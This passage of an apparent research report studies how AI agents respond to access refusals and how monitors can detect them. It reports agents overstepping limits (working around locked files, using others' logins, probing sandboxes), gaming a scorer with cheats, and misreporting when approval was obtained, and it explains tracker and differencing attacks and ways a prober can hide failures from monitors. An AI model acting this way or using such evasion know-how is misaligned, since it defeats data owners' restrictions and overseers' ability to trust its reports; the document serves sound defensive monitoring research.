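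Two runs with the same tool calls can also differ in whether the agent disclosed the refusal. Suppose the agent asks the charity whether it may use another source. The charity can make an informed decision if the agent mentions that the court closed the case records. If the agent leaves that out, a "yes" from the charity does much less to justify using the other source.

Disclosure after the event has a more limited effect. In an example from *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent running on Meta's Muse Glimmer worked around a denied edit to a locked file, then reported both the denial and the workaround. The report did not make the edit legitimate, but it gave the user a chance to undo it. In another example, an agent stopped a group of computers and got approval only afterwards, but wrote in its report that it had "requested and obtained permission". An overseer would have to compare the times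 of the two events to notice that the approval came second.

### Do blocked tasks cause the behaviour?

An agent that has what it needs has no reason to keep looking, so blocked and impossible tasks are an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack on vulnerable software. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 percent, despite many attempts. Yet 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198, so a never-solved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a task some model had solved. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents.

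Earlier cases suggest how this happens. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried to make an internal package server fetch outside material for it. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed, so it left a note on the same server asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

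OpenAI concludes that the unsolved tasks were a significant factor in the agents' probing of their sandbox. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. An agent that has solved its task has no need to ask others for help, so a message board would fill with posts about unsolved tasks even if agents on solvable ones had probed just as often. Some of the 198 never-solved tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible, and hard tasks keep an agent running longer, which gives it more time to find the board. The figures on reasoning have a similar weakness, since an agent with a larger reasoning allowance can take more steps and has more chances to misbehave.

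Training may also be a cause. According to OpenAI, training had rewarded agents for some successful probing of their environment, and such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident. An impossible task may bring out that habit without having created it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. During those days, their main obstacle was the scorer rather than any single unsolvable task.

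Experiments that change one condition at a time give better evidence. Jha and colleagues introduced harmless errors, such as a missing web page or a file the agent lacked permission to read, and compared the results with runs of the same tasks without errors. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, and in half of these cases it did not tell the user. The comparison linked exploration after an error with unsafe behaviour. More reasoning effort did not reduce the problem. "Unsafe" is a broad category here that includes emails to strangers and unsupported claims in the final report, so the figure is not a rate of evading refusals.

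*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) varied the pressure on agents to finish a task. In each of its 97 office scenarios, the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule, and nobody was available to ask. In the persistence condition, the software told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. This raised the violation rate for rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent, averaged over 12 open models. When the user stated the same rules directly, the rate rose from 4.7 to 8.5 percent. In half of the runs where the agent broke a rule only under persistence, it did so before the software had sent it back at all, so the initial instruction was often enough.

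No scenario with a rule could be completed legitimately, so this study measures the effect of pressure, not of impossibility. Results also varied widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1 percent of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer to testing an impossible task. When they locked the source file that contained the bug, an agent could only get round the lock or report failure, and the three models they tested got round it in 89 to 100 percent of runs. When they locked the test file instead, an agent could still do part of the job by repairing the source, and the models got round the lock in 40 to 94 percent of runs. The team suggests that partial success makes it easier for an agent to stop, but this explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues,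 2025) had earlier used coding tests that contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. Making the test files read-only reduced the cheating but did not end it.

*Permission Denied* found that the share of runs with at least one blocked action was higher when the policy interfered more with the task. The share was 14.4 percent where the reference solution still worked, 51.6 percent where the task needed a different solution, and 67.8 percent where the policy ruled out any solution. The paper reports these as associations rather than causes. Agents rarely gave up under the restrictions. On the solvable tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent of runs. Before any agent starts, an operator can predict which tasks will produce the most denials by testing whether the reference solution still works.

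Blocked tasks and pressure to finish probably drive some of the behaviour, but the available route matters at least as much. Lim and Neo's three models got round a locked file in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, but used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6. The second figure is probably too low, since in some sessions the agent never came across the login. Even so, an agent willing to change a file permission may not be willing to use someone else's login.

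### Which features can a monitor observe?

Increases in privilege and the use of someone else's credentials are the easiest features to observe. If the operator lists the agent's tools by privilege level, a monitor can flag the move to the maintenance interface without any information about evictions. It can also compare the credentials used in each login with those the operator issued for the task. Disclosure is almost as easy to check, because the monitor only has to look for a mention of the refusal in the agent's messages.

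A monitor needs the full text of the query, the user's instruction and the scope of the refusal to judge whether the agent is now seeking different information. It is even harder to judge whether the publisher of a new source had the right to share it, because a web address shows only where a file came from.

Signals that ignore authority are poor at distinguishing authorised actions from matched unauthorised ones. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that score what caused an agent's action, using 48 authorised actions and their unauthorised counterparts. With the threshold set to flag no harmless actions in the test, a scorer based on the Llama model missed 75 percent of the unauthorised actions, and one based on Gemma missed 62.5 percent.

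Monitors need the most knowledge of the task when judging whether an agent's use of an emergency procedure was legitimate. In many of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, the agent's tools offered an option for urgent cases, and an internal document stated when staff could use it. The most common kind of violation was taking such an option after the normal one was blocked, which accounted for 52 of the 178 violations that a judge model examined. The software accepts the command whether or not the document's conditions are met, so a monitor needs the document and the facts of the case, such as whether an incident is open. It can often find the document's text in the trajectory, because in 98.3 percent of document-rule violations under persistence, a tool had displayed the rule to the agent before the agent first used any work tools.

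## How can a monitor recognise the same question asked in other words or in parts?

Even with the full text of every query and a clear refusal record, a monitor still has to work out which later queries are attempts to get the refused information. In the earlier payroll case, the fact reading also forbids inferring Ana's salary. Ana is employee 4471, and the payroll office refused the query "What is the salary of employee 4471?" The monitor has to identify later queries whose answers would reveal that figure.

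### The same question in other words

The simplest method is to search later queries for identifiers from the refused one, such as the employee number and the word "salary". A monitor that raises an alert at either identifier will wrongly flag "Which floor does employee 4471 work on?" Requiring both avoids that false alarm. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of databases that people query in plain language, uses combined rules of this kind, such as one that forbids seeing students' names together with their learning disabilities. But neither version catches "What does the engineer who joined in March earn?", even if employee 4471 was the only engineer who joined that month.

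Comparing text by similarity works better with synonyms. A language model turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor measures how close two embeddings are. Queries on related subjects tend to be close even if their answers are quite different. "What is the salary band for employee 4471's grade?" closely resembles the refused query, although the band is public. "How much did the company pay into Ana's pension last year?" resembles it less, but the answer can reveal her salary. If the company contributes 5 percent of salary, an answer of 4,000 means that Ana earns 80,000.

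A monitor model can instead judge whether two queries have the same answer. It might well infer that the engineer who joined in March is Ana. It fails when the connection is in a document it wasn't given. For example, "What does post 17-B cost per year?" looks like a budgeting question without the staff chart that lists Ana in that post.

It is also better to ask the model whether someone who knows what the agent already knows could work out the refused fact from the new answer than to ask whether the two queries have the same answer. If the top of Ana's published band also happens to be 80,000, a query about the band has the same answer as the refused query but doesn't reveal what she earns. The pension query reveals her salary exactly, even though its answer is different.

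An operator might use the two cheap methods as a filter and send only close matches to the model. This saves money, but the filter could remove the pension query, which only the model can catch. Refusals are a small part of most runs, so having the model read every query that follows one is probably better.

### Parts that are harmless on their own

All three methods compare the refused query with one later query at a time. An agent can also combine several answers, none of which reveals the fact on its own. Suppose Ana's team has six engineers with an average salary of 70,000, and the five who joined before her average 68,000. The six salaries add up to 420,000 and the five to 340,000, so Ana earns the difference, 80,000.

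This is called differencing. A rule that allowed averages only for groups of five or more would permit both queries. Rounding the averages to the nearest thousand would help a little. The totals could then be off by as much as 3,000 and 2,500, and the agent would learn only that Ana earns between 74,500 and 85,500.

Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s for databases that release statistics about people but keep individual records confidential. A common safeguard was to refuse any query that covered very few records or nearly all of them. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this safeguard almost always fails. A questioner can get round it with a tracker, a description of a group that lets them calculate a refused statistic from permitted ones.

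Denning and colleagues give the example of a database of 12 people at an invented university. The database answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 of them. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of "female computer science professors". The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all women ($90,000) and then of all women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The second group is called an individual tracker, which Denning and colleagues credit to earlier work by Schlörer. It works for one person and requires some prior knowledge about her.

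A general tracker works for every refused group in the database. It can be any group T that contains at least twice the minimum number of records and leaves at least twice the minimum outside it. Here the seven men will do. For a refused group C that is too small to query, the total is

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

Together, the first two terms count everyone once and the members of C a second time, and the last two subtract everyone once. For Dodd, the questioner gets 119,000 for "men or female computer science professors" and 90,000 for "women or female computer science professors". Subtracting the men's 104,000 and the women's 90,000 from their sum leaves 15,000 again. Each of the four queries covers a permitted number of people.

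Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. A questioner who knows ten characteristics of a patient can find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries, which is little work for an agent that writes its own scripts. General trackers can be even easier to find. If every value in a category is equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups work as general trackers, so a guess is likely to succeed.

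A monitor therefore can't rely on a list of suspicious groups, because "men" is a general tracker in this database and also one of the most common ways to break down a table. It can instead check how the queried groups overlap. In both of the Dodd calculations, two of the groups differ by exactly one person, as do the two groups in Ana's team.

Comparing groups in pairs still isn't enough. An agent could ask for the total pay of Ana and Tomas, then of Ana and Mei, then of Tomas and Mei. No group is another group plus one person, but adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives twice Ana's salary.

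### Checking each query against all earlier answers

Query auditing handles such cases by examining all the answers together. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov asks whether the answer to a new query, combined with all earlier answers, would reveal protected information. An auditor can check this afterwards to detect a breach, or before each answer to prevent one, though refusing to answer can itself reveal information.

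For exact totals of ordinary numbers, the check is routine algebra. The auditor writes each query as a row, with a 1 for each person in the group and a 0 for everyone else. With Ana in the last place, the two queries about her team are:

1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 0

If the auditor can add, subtract and scale the rows to get one with a 1 in Ana's place and 0 everywhere else, the answers determine her salary. Here, subtracting the second row from the first produces that row. An average can be treated as a total once the size of the group is known. The method catches differencing, both kinds of tracker and the three pairs without a separate rule for each.

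Attributes with only two possible values, called Boolean attributes, are harder to audit. Suppose the refused fact is whether Ana is on sick leave, and the agent asks how many of Ana and Tomas are on sick leave. If the answer is "two", the agent learns that Ana is on sick leave, although no combination of rows isolates her. To notice this, the auditor has to take into account that each person counts as either 0 or 1.

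Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that this problem is hard in general. Deciding whether a set of such counts determines any person's value is coNP-complete, as Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) state the result in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*. An auditor can show that the answers are safe by giving, for each person, two possible databases that fit every answer and differ on that person. Finding these databases may require a huge search, because twenty people allow about a million combinations of yes and no, and sixty allow more than a billion billion. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

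The result concerns the worst cases, so an operator cannot expect an exact checker to be fast on every set of queries. Auditing twenty people need not be slow, and clever software may handle many larger cases. The operator could restrict the kinds of query an agent may send, or set a time limit and treat an unfinished check as unresolved rather than safe.

A monitor could also use a less exact test. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) compares a batch of queries with a "forbidden view", the part of the database that should have stayed confidential. It considers several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in how reliably they detect disclosure and how hard they are to compute. One of the weaker definitions allows an efficient check for a large class of queries. In the payroll case, the object field of the refusal record could supply the forbidden view.

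Jonsson and Krokhin also study partial disclosure, where the answers narrow a value to at most K possibilities. For some kinds of query, this is quick to check for one value of K and coNP-complete for the next. The access owner may care about partial disclosure because an agent that has narrowed Ana's pay to two neighbouring bands has learned most of what the payroll office wanted to hide.

All of these audits are also limited in practice because they account only for answers that passed through the auditor. If the agent has read Tomas's salary in an email, it can immediately work out Ana's salary from the total for Ana and Tomas, and an auditor that monitors only the database will report no problem.

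### Measuring progress towards the refused fact

An exact audit says whether the agent could have worked out the fact. It's often useful to know how close the agent has come. Let X be the refused fact and let H(X given history) be the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen the history so far. The progress that a new answer brings is the fall in that uncertainty:

progress = H(X given history) − H(X given history and the new answer)

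H is the entropy from information theory, measured in bits. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible values, where p is the probability of each value. For N equally likely values, it equals log₂ N. If Ana's salary could be in any of eight equally likely bands, the uncertainty is 3 bits. An answer that rules out half the bands leaves 2 bits, which is 1 bit of progress, and two more answers that each halve the remaining bands would identify the right one. An answer that rules out a single band leaves 2.81 bits, which is only 0.19 bits of progress.

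A monitor should track how much uncertainty remains after all the answers given since the refusal, as well as how much each answer removes. In Ana's team, either average alone reveals little about her salary, but the two together determine it. A monitor that measured each answer separately would record only two small leaks. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a related point about agents that pass their outputs along a chain. Each agent may keep within a limit on how much its output reveals about its own sensitive data, measured as the average fall in uncertainty, but the chain as a whole can still reveal much more.

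A single answer can make the measure of progress negative. If the history made one band 90 percent likely and a new answer rules it out, the remaining uncertainty goes up, although the agent has learned something important. So a negative value for one answer doesn't prove that the query was harmless. Averaged over all the answers a query might receive, progress can't be negative.

The calculation is hard to apply to free text because it needs a list of possible answers with a probability for each. A question about pay can use salary bands, but "Why did the legal team close the contract?" has no ready-made list, and two analysts could divide up the possible reasons quite differently. The agent's model may also have learned from its training data what engineers at such companies usually earn, so the agent's initial uncertainty is unknown. It is also unclear how much information to attribute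 to a remark such as "Ana's raise took her just past Tomas", which reveals a great deal about Ana's pay to an agent that already has Tomas's. A monitor model could estimate probabilities before and after each answer, but these would describe its own uncertainty, not the agent's.

Simpler methods can rank harmless conversations as more dangerous than harmful ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) scores how much sensitive information a conversation has accumulated by extracting names, places and similar items and weighting them by sensitivity. In part of the test data, the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the harmful ones were about fictional people. The software found more names in the harmless conversations, so it sometimes gave them higher scores.

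A more direct test is to have a second model try to deduce the refused fact, once with the agent's history and once without it. If it succeeds only with the history, the agent has probably collected enough information to know the answer. This measures disclosure rather than intent, and only someone who has the true answer, usually the access owner, can check the deduction.

### Experiments with cumulative monitors

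A cumulative monitor evaluates each request together with the earlier ones. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors on users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2025) presents a dataset of such tasks, with pieces checked by people, and reports that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the tasks harder to recognise.

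Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, extended that dataset. They had Google's Gemma 4 model play both the agent and its tools in 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. They compared monitors that read different amounts of each run. The figures below are for monitors that also ran on Gemma 4, with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs flagged) of at most 10 percent.

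| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs first flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole run so far; judges the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole run so far; judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a first step extracts from the run so far | 93.2% | 49.5% |

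"The right time" runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the alert thresholds on the same runs they scored. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the figures for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Reading the whole run raises the share of harmful runs flagged by about 15 to 17 percentage points. But a monitor that read one message at a time flagged 78.4 percent, so most of these tasks, though divided into steps, contained at least one step that looked bad on its own. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In the payroll case, a similar monitor would raise an alert when the agent had asked for only one of the two averages.

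Monitors also have trouble recognising when an agent has started something suspicious but not carried it out. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 further runs in which the agent's model declined the user's harmful request partway through. When it declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the runs for most of the monitor models tested. Monitors might well also flag an agent that starts to look for refused information and then stops.

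Cumulative reading also takes more computation. A monitor that rereads a run of 40 equally long messages from the beginning each time a new one arrives will process the equivalent of 820 messages instead of 40, unless it can reuse earlier computation. The version that extracts quotations needs two model calls for each of the agent's messages. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, limit computation by scoring each request with a lightweight check, grouping similar requests, and calling a second model only when a request or its group looks suspicious. This added almost no delay for about 99 percent of the simulated traffic.

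At modest false-positive rates, Brown and colleagues' ordinary monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught nearly every cyberattack divided into parts within a single conversation, but only about 20 percent of those spread over several accounts. The version that grouped requests across accounts caught the spread-out attacks about 30 percent earlier, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

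A monitor can also do well on such tests just by measuring the length of a conversation. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison case had one, so counting messages separated the two groups perfectly. They therefore built 1,200 conversations of eight turns each and matched harmful and harmless ones by topic. They trained a small model on a reworded version of this artificial data and tested it on 972 conversations of equal length, with attacks written by people. The model ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that keeps looking after a refusal also tends to produce a longer run than one that stops, so a monitor trained on such runs could easily learn to measure length.

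### From harmful requests to refused information

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) comes closer to the case of an agent pursuing a withheld fact. In its 119 scenarios, several agents each hold a table that is harmless on its own. For example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another matches customer numbers to purchases, and a third links products to health conditions through insurance claims. An agent that questions all three agents can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The researchers gave the questioning agent a correct plan, so the results are close to the most such an agent could extract.

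Agents that reasoned about each query using only their own table blocked as few as 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive queries. When they also received a list of the sensitive combinations and the earlier queries, and had to estimate what the questioner already knew, they blocked 89 to 97 percent. But only 53 to 62 percent of harmless tasks then succeeded, compared with 65 to 76 percent under lighter defences. When the agents instead pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86 to 90 percent of the sensitive queries, and 66 to 70 percent of harmless tasks succeeded. The stronger defences added several kinds of information at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the shared history alone.

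Monitoring refused agents may be easier than detecting misuse in these tests. A misuse monitor has to infer what the pieces will add up to, but after an access refusal the target is already known, so the refusal record can serve as Patil and colleagues' list of sensitive combinations does. The agent also may not try to disguise its queries, whereas the attackers in the misuse tests split their tasks to avoid notice.

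Other differences will probably make detection harder. Phishing and hacking look suspicious whoever does them, which is partly why a monitor could catch so many of those tasks from a single message. The payroll office handles Ana's salary every day, so a query about it is suspicious only because the agent was refused it. Agents also often split their work into small queries for innocent reasons, and a department report may well need both averages.

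Detection rates from the misuse tests are therefore probably too high for this use, and none of the experiments begins with a refusal addressed to the agent. A suitable test could follow the design of Liu and colleagues' data. They wrote sequences of database queries that together reveal a protected fact, then made harmless versions by replacing the queries the inference depended on. If a refusal were placed before both versions, a monitor that reacts only to the topic would flag them equally often.

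## What do refusals and error messages reveal, and how is probing detected?

An auditor that checks only the answers an agent received will miss what the agent learned from requests that failed. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), an agent tries to read a salary record and is denied. The denial returns no part of the record, but the agent can infer that the record exists and is protected. A "not found" error would have suggested that there was no such record. If the denial includes a reason, the agent may also learn what category of sensitive data the record holds.

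How much a refusal reveals depends on what the agent knew before. Every employee has a salary, so a refusal to show Ana's reveals nothing new. But Ana may or may not have a disciplinary file. If the agent thought both equally likely, a "permission denied" that confirms the file exists gives it one bit of information. An agent that requests twenty files and notes which are forbidden and which are missing can gain up to twenty bits, and so learn part of what the organisation protects. Chinaei also cites evidence that agents have inferred from blocked calls alone that someone was monitoring them.

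Software that tracks only returned data misses this because no protected data reaches the agent, so Chinaei's system also records denied actions in its graph of the run. But an agent can't help learning that a file exists if the server's reply reveals it. An overseer should worry only when the agent uses that knowledge to help it obtain the refused information, or sends requests to collect such replies.

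### A refusal that gives away the answer

Let a, b and c be the bonuses of three colleagues, in thousands of euros. An agent already knows that the largest is 9 and now asks for the larger of a and b. The auditor answers unless the answer would expose c.

If the larger of a and b is 9, an answer tells the agent that one of those two colleagues received 9, but not which one, and c could be anything up to 9, so the auditor answers. If the larger of a and b is 7, an answer would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only when a and b are both below 9, so an agent that knows this rule can conclude from the refusal that c, the bonus it was meant to protect, is 9, even without seeing the 7.

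One refusal can reveal several people's data. In an example from Shmatikov's slides, the questioner knows that three values add up to 15 and asks for the largest. If the largest were above 5, many combinations would fit and the auditor could safely answer. A refusal therefore means that the largest is exactly 5, so all three values are 5.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to prevent this. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse using only the queries so far and the answers it has already given, without consulting the true answer to the new query. It refuses if any answer that fits this history would expose someone. The questioner has the same history and could work out the decision in advance, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data. In the bonus example, an answer below 9 is possible and would expose c, so the auditor always refuses.

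The simulatable auditor also refuses harmless queries. If each of the three colleagues is equally likely to have the largest bonus, the larger of a and b is 9 two times in three, and answering would then expose nobody, but the auditor refuses every time. Researchers later designed auditors that answer more queries but allow a controlled leak. Still, the thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* warns that an attacker could use some earlier auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data. An agent can send thousands of queries with little effort, so the extra refusals are probably worth accepting for confidential records.

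Most systems that agents use don't audit sums or maximums, but the same principle applies to them. The decision should depend on the request and not on the protected data. If a server checks whether the account may open a folder before looking for the file, it can return the same refusal for every file name in that folder. A server that looks for the file first reveals which names exist. A filter that reads each result and withholds any that mention an illness inherently leaks information, because every refusal reveals that the result mentions one.

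### What probing looks like

Probing means sending requests mainly to learn from how the system responds. A probing agent usually tries many distinct targets and changes one small thing at a time, so that any difference between two replies must come from that change. It also makes little use of the content it receives, often moving on to the next request as soon as one succeeds.

Suppose an agent has to prepare a headcount. It requests the personnel files of employees 4460 to 4479, receives twelve refusals and eight "not found" replies, and then starts on the next twenty numbers. It now knows which of the first twenty numbers belong to employees, without having opened a file.

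Innocent work can show any of these features. A research agent visits many pages, and an agent correcting a malformed request also changes one thing at a time. A tool that checks for broken links only needs to know whether each page exists. How the agent uses successful replies is probably the best clue, because an agent that has fixed its request normally stops varying it and works with the result. A monitor can measure this as the share of returned items that appear in later steps or in the final report.

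### A test that updates after every request

Network security has a similar problem with port scanners, which try many addresses on a network to find machines to attack. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of its attempts fail, while ordinary visitors usually connect to servers that exist. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, based a test for scanners on this difference.

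Applied to agents, the test compares two hypotheses. An innocent agent's requests succeed 80 percent of the time, and a probing agent's succeed 20 percent of the time. Each outcome changes the odds that the agent is probing:

- A failure multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- A success multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The test starts at even odds, or 1. The operator sets the thresholds by choosing acceptable error rates. To detect 99 percent of probing agents and flag at most about 1 percent of innocent ones, the test raises an alert at 0.99/0.01 = 99 and clears the agent at 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Three straight failures bring the odds to only 64, so the test doesn't raise an alert until a fourth brings them to 256.

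A success partway through delays the alert:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Odds | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Each success cancels one failure. The test raises an alert once failures outnumber successes by four, and clears the agent once successes lead by four.

If the two success rates are right and the outcomes are independent, the test flags one in 257 innocent agents and misses one in 257 probing agents. Both error rates are lower than the operator asked for because the odds jump from 64 to 256, overshooting the threshold. The test needs an average of 6.6 requests to reach a decision, compared with the 5.4 given by Jung and colleagues' approximate formula, which ignores the overshoot.

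Even odds are just a convenient starting assumption. If one agent in a thousand is probing, the odds start at 1 to 999, and four straight failures raise them to only about 1 to 4. An alert is then a reason to review the run, but it is well short of proof that the agent was probing.

Jung and colleagues replayed a day's traffic from each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, their test found 96 percent of the scanners, after each had tried about four addresses on average. The laboratory's existing detector, which flagged a visitor only after it had tried 20 addresses, found 15 percent. The new test also flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors, 29 of which were web crawlers and proxies (servers that pass on other people's requests).

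These results probably make the test look better than it is. Nobody knew for certain which visitors were scanners, so the team identified most of them by their high share of failed connections, the same property the test measures. The team called this argument "nearly circular".

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose the payroll database goes down and an innocent agent sends the same query four times. A test that counted every attempt would raise an alert, even though all four failures had one cause. Jung and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first attempt at each distinct address. Under the same rule, four attempts at one record count as one failure, and the odds stay at 4. Agents need this protection because they often retry blocked actions.

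Counting distinct targets doesn't help when one fault affects many of them. An agent that asks for five different records during the outage gets five failures, which would bring the odds to 1,024. But the outage affects innocent and probing agents alike, so these failures should leave the odds unchanged. A monitor should leave timeouts, rate limits and server errors out of the count, and check whether other agents had trouble with the same tool at the time. An expired password can also cause a long run of refusals, which should count as one.

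The test also depends heavily on the assumed success rates. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services in many networks come and go, so innocent visitors fail more often. Innocent agents with narrow permissions also fail more often. If they succeed only half the time, a test that still assumes 80 percent will flag half of them. If the operator corrects the assumed rate to 50 percent, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and an alert takes ten straight failures. An operator should estimate both rates from its own logs before relying on the test.

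Jung and colleagues' test also stops tracking a visitor once it reaches a verdict, so an agent that opened four permitted files at the start of a run would be cleared before its first refusal. For agents, it makes more sense to start the test at an access refusal and count only requests that bear on the refused information. Otherwise, successes from ordinary work will cancel out the failures. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a scanner could hide its failures in the same way. However, each restart of the test adds another chance of a false alert. Over fifty restarts, an innocent agent has an 18 percent chance of triggering at least one.

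The test will never flag an agent that tries many ways into one closed record, because that agent has only one target. Jung and colleagues likewise left out scans that try many services on a single machine. A monitor also needs to count separately the methods an agent has tried on each refused item. A different test, in Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, measures how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. It could catch a probing agent whose requests mostly succeed, but it could also flag an agent that is quickly reading a long list of pages.

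### How much should an error message explain?

The simplest way to limit leaks is to return the same message, such as "Request failed", for every failure. *KAIJU* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before carrying it out, takes roughly this approach. It reports only that a step failed, so that the agent can't use the reason for the block to rephrase the command, try another tool, or test where the boundary lies.

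But a uniform message also doesn't give an honest agent the reason it needs to stop. If the agent can't tell a refusal from a fault, it may reasonably try again or look elsewhere. *AC4A* instead describes the denied access in the error message, so that the agent can respond appropriately.

Experiments mostly support telling agents why a call was denied. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks, with software that checked every tool call against a formal policy. In one condition, agents learned only that a denied call had not been executed. In the other, they also learned which rule it violated and received a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With these explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of actions that agents recovered rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose for four of the five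 models but fell for the largest, from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. Each task ran only once per condition, so chance may account for some of these differences.

*MetaPermit* (2026) compared three kinds of denial on 70 cases in which an agent faced an attack. Among cases with any denial, the agent was denied at least twice in 56 percent when the message explained which condition had failed, 70 percent when the message was generic, and 77 percent when there was no message. The agent still completed the user's task in half of these cases with an explanation, and in about a third without one. No attack succeeded when the agent got an explanation, but 70 cases with a single model are too few to rule out that explanations sometimes help an attacker.

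If explaining refusals reduces innocent retries, the remaining attempts are more informative for a monitor. But agents differ widely in how they respond to explanations. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused questions it could not answer and explained why. Three models then declined to answer 83.7 percent of these questions on average, up from 24.4 percent with an ordinary search tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, raising the share to 17.3 percent. Agents may react differently when they are refused for lack of permission, since this tool refused because it lacked the answer.

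Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that agents tested by the security lab Irregular, in a setting with few safeguards, obtained restricted data in 107 of 120 runs despite warnings. Explaining a refusal can help an agent that is inclined to stop, but the access control has to work even if the agent ignores the explanation.

The safety of explaining a refusal also depends on the rule behind it. An agent that learns which words a filter blocks can choose others. In Sankar and colleagues' system, an agent gains little by learning that the customer must confirm an exchange, because the software takes the confirmation from the customer and ignores the agent's claims. Operators can therefore explain rules that an agent can satisfy only with real permission, and say less about filters that match text.

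A message can also be uniform and still give a useful reason. For example, a server can answer every request for an employee's file with "Personnel files are closed to this account. Ask the payroll office," whether or not the file exists. An honest agent learns that it was refused, that the refusal covers all personnel files, and whom to ask, but a probing agent learns nothing about any particular employee. The server should also take equally long to reply whether or not the file exists, because a difference in timing could reveal which files exist. It can record the exact reason in a log that only the overseer can read, so a monitor can still distinguish a refused request from a missing file. The drawback is that an honest agent that mistypes an employee number will think it was refused and may contact the payroll office about someone who doesn't exist.

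## Can denied data be tracked through an agent's steps?

An overseer can suspect from a count of failed requests that an agent is probing, but has to follow the data to find out whether the agent obtained what it was refused. Information-flow tracking does this with taint labels. Each piece of data carries a label, and software copies the label onto anything derived from that data.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

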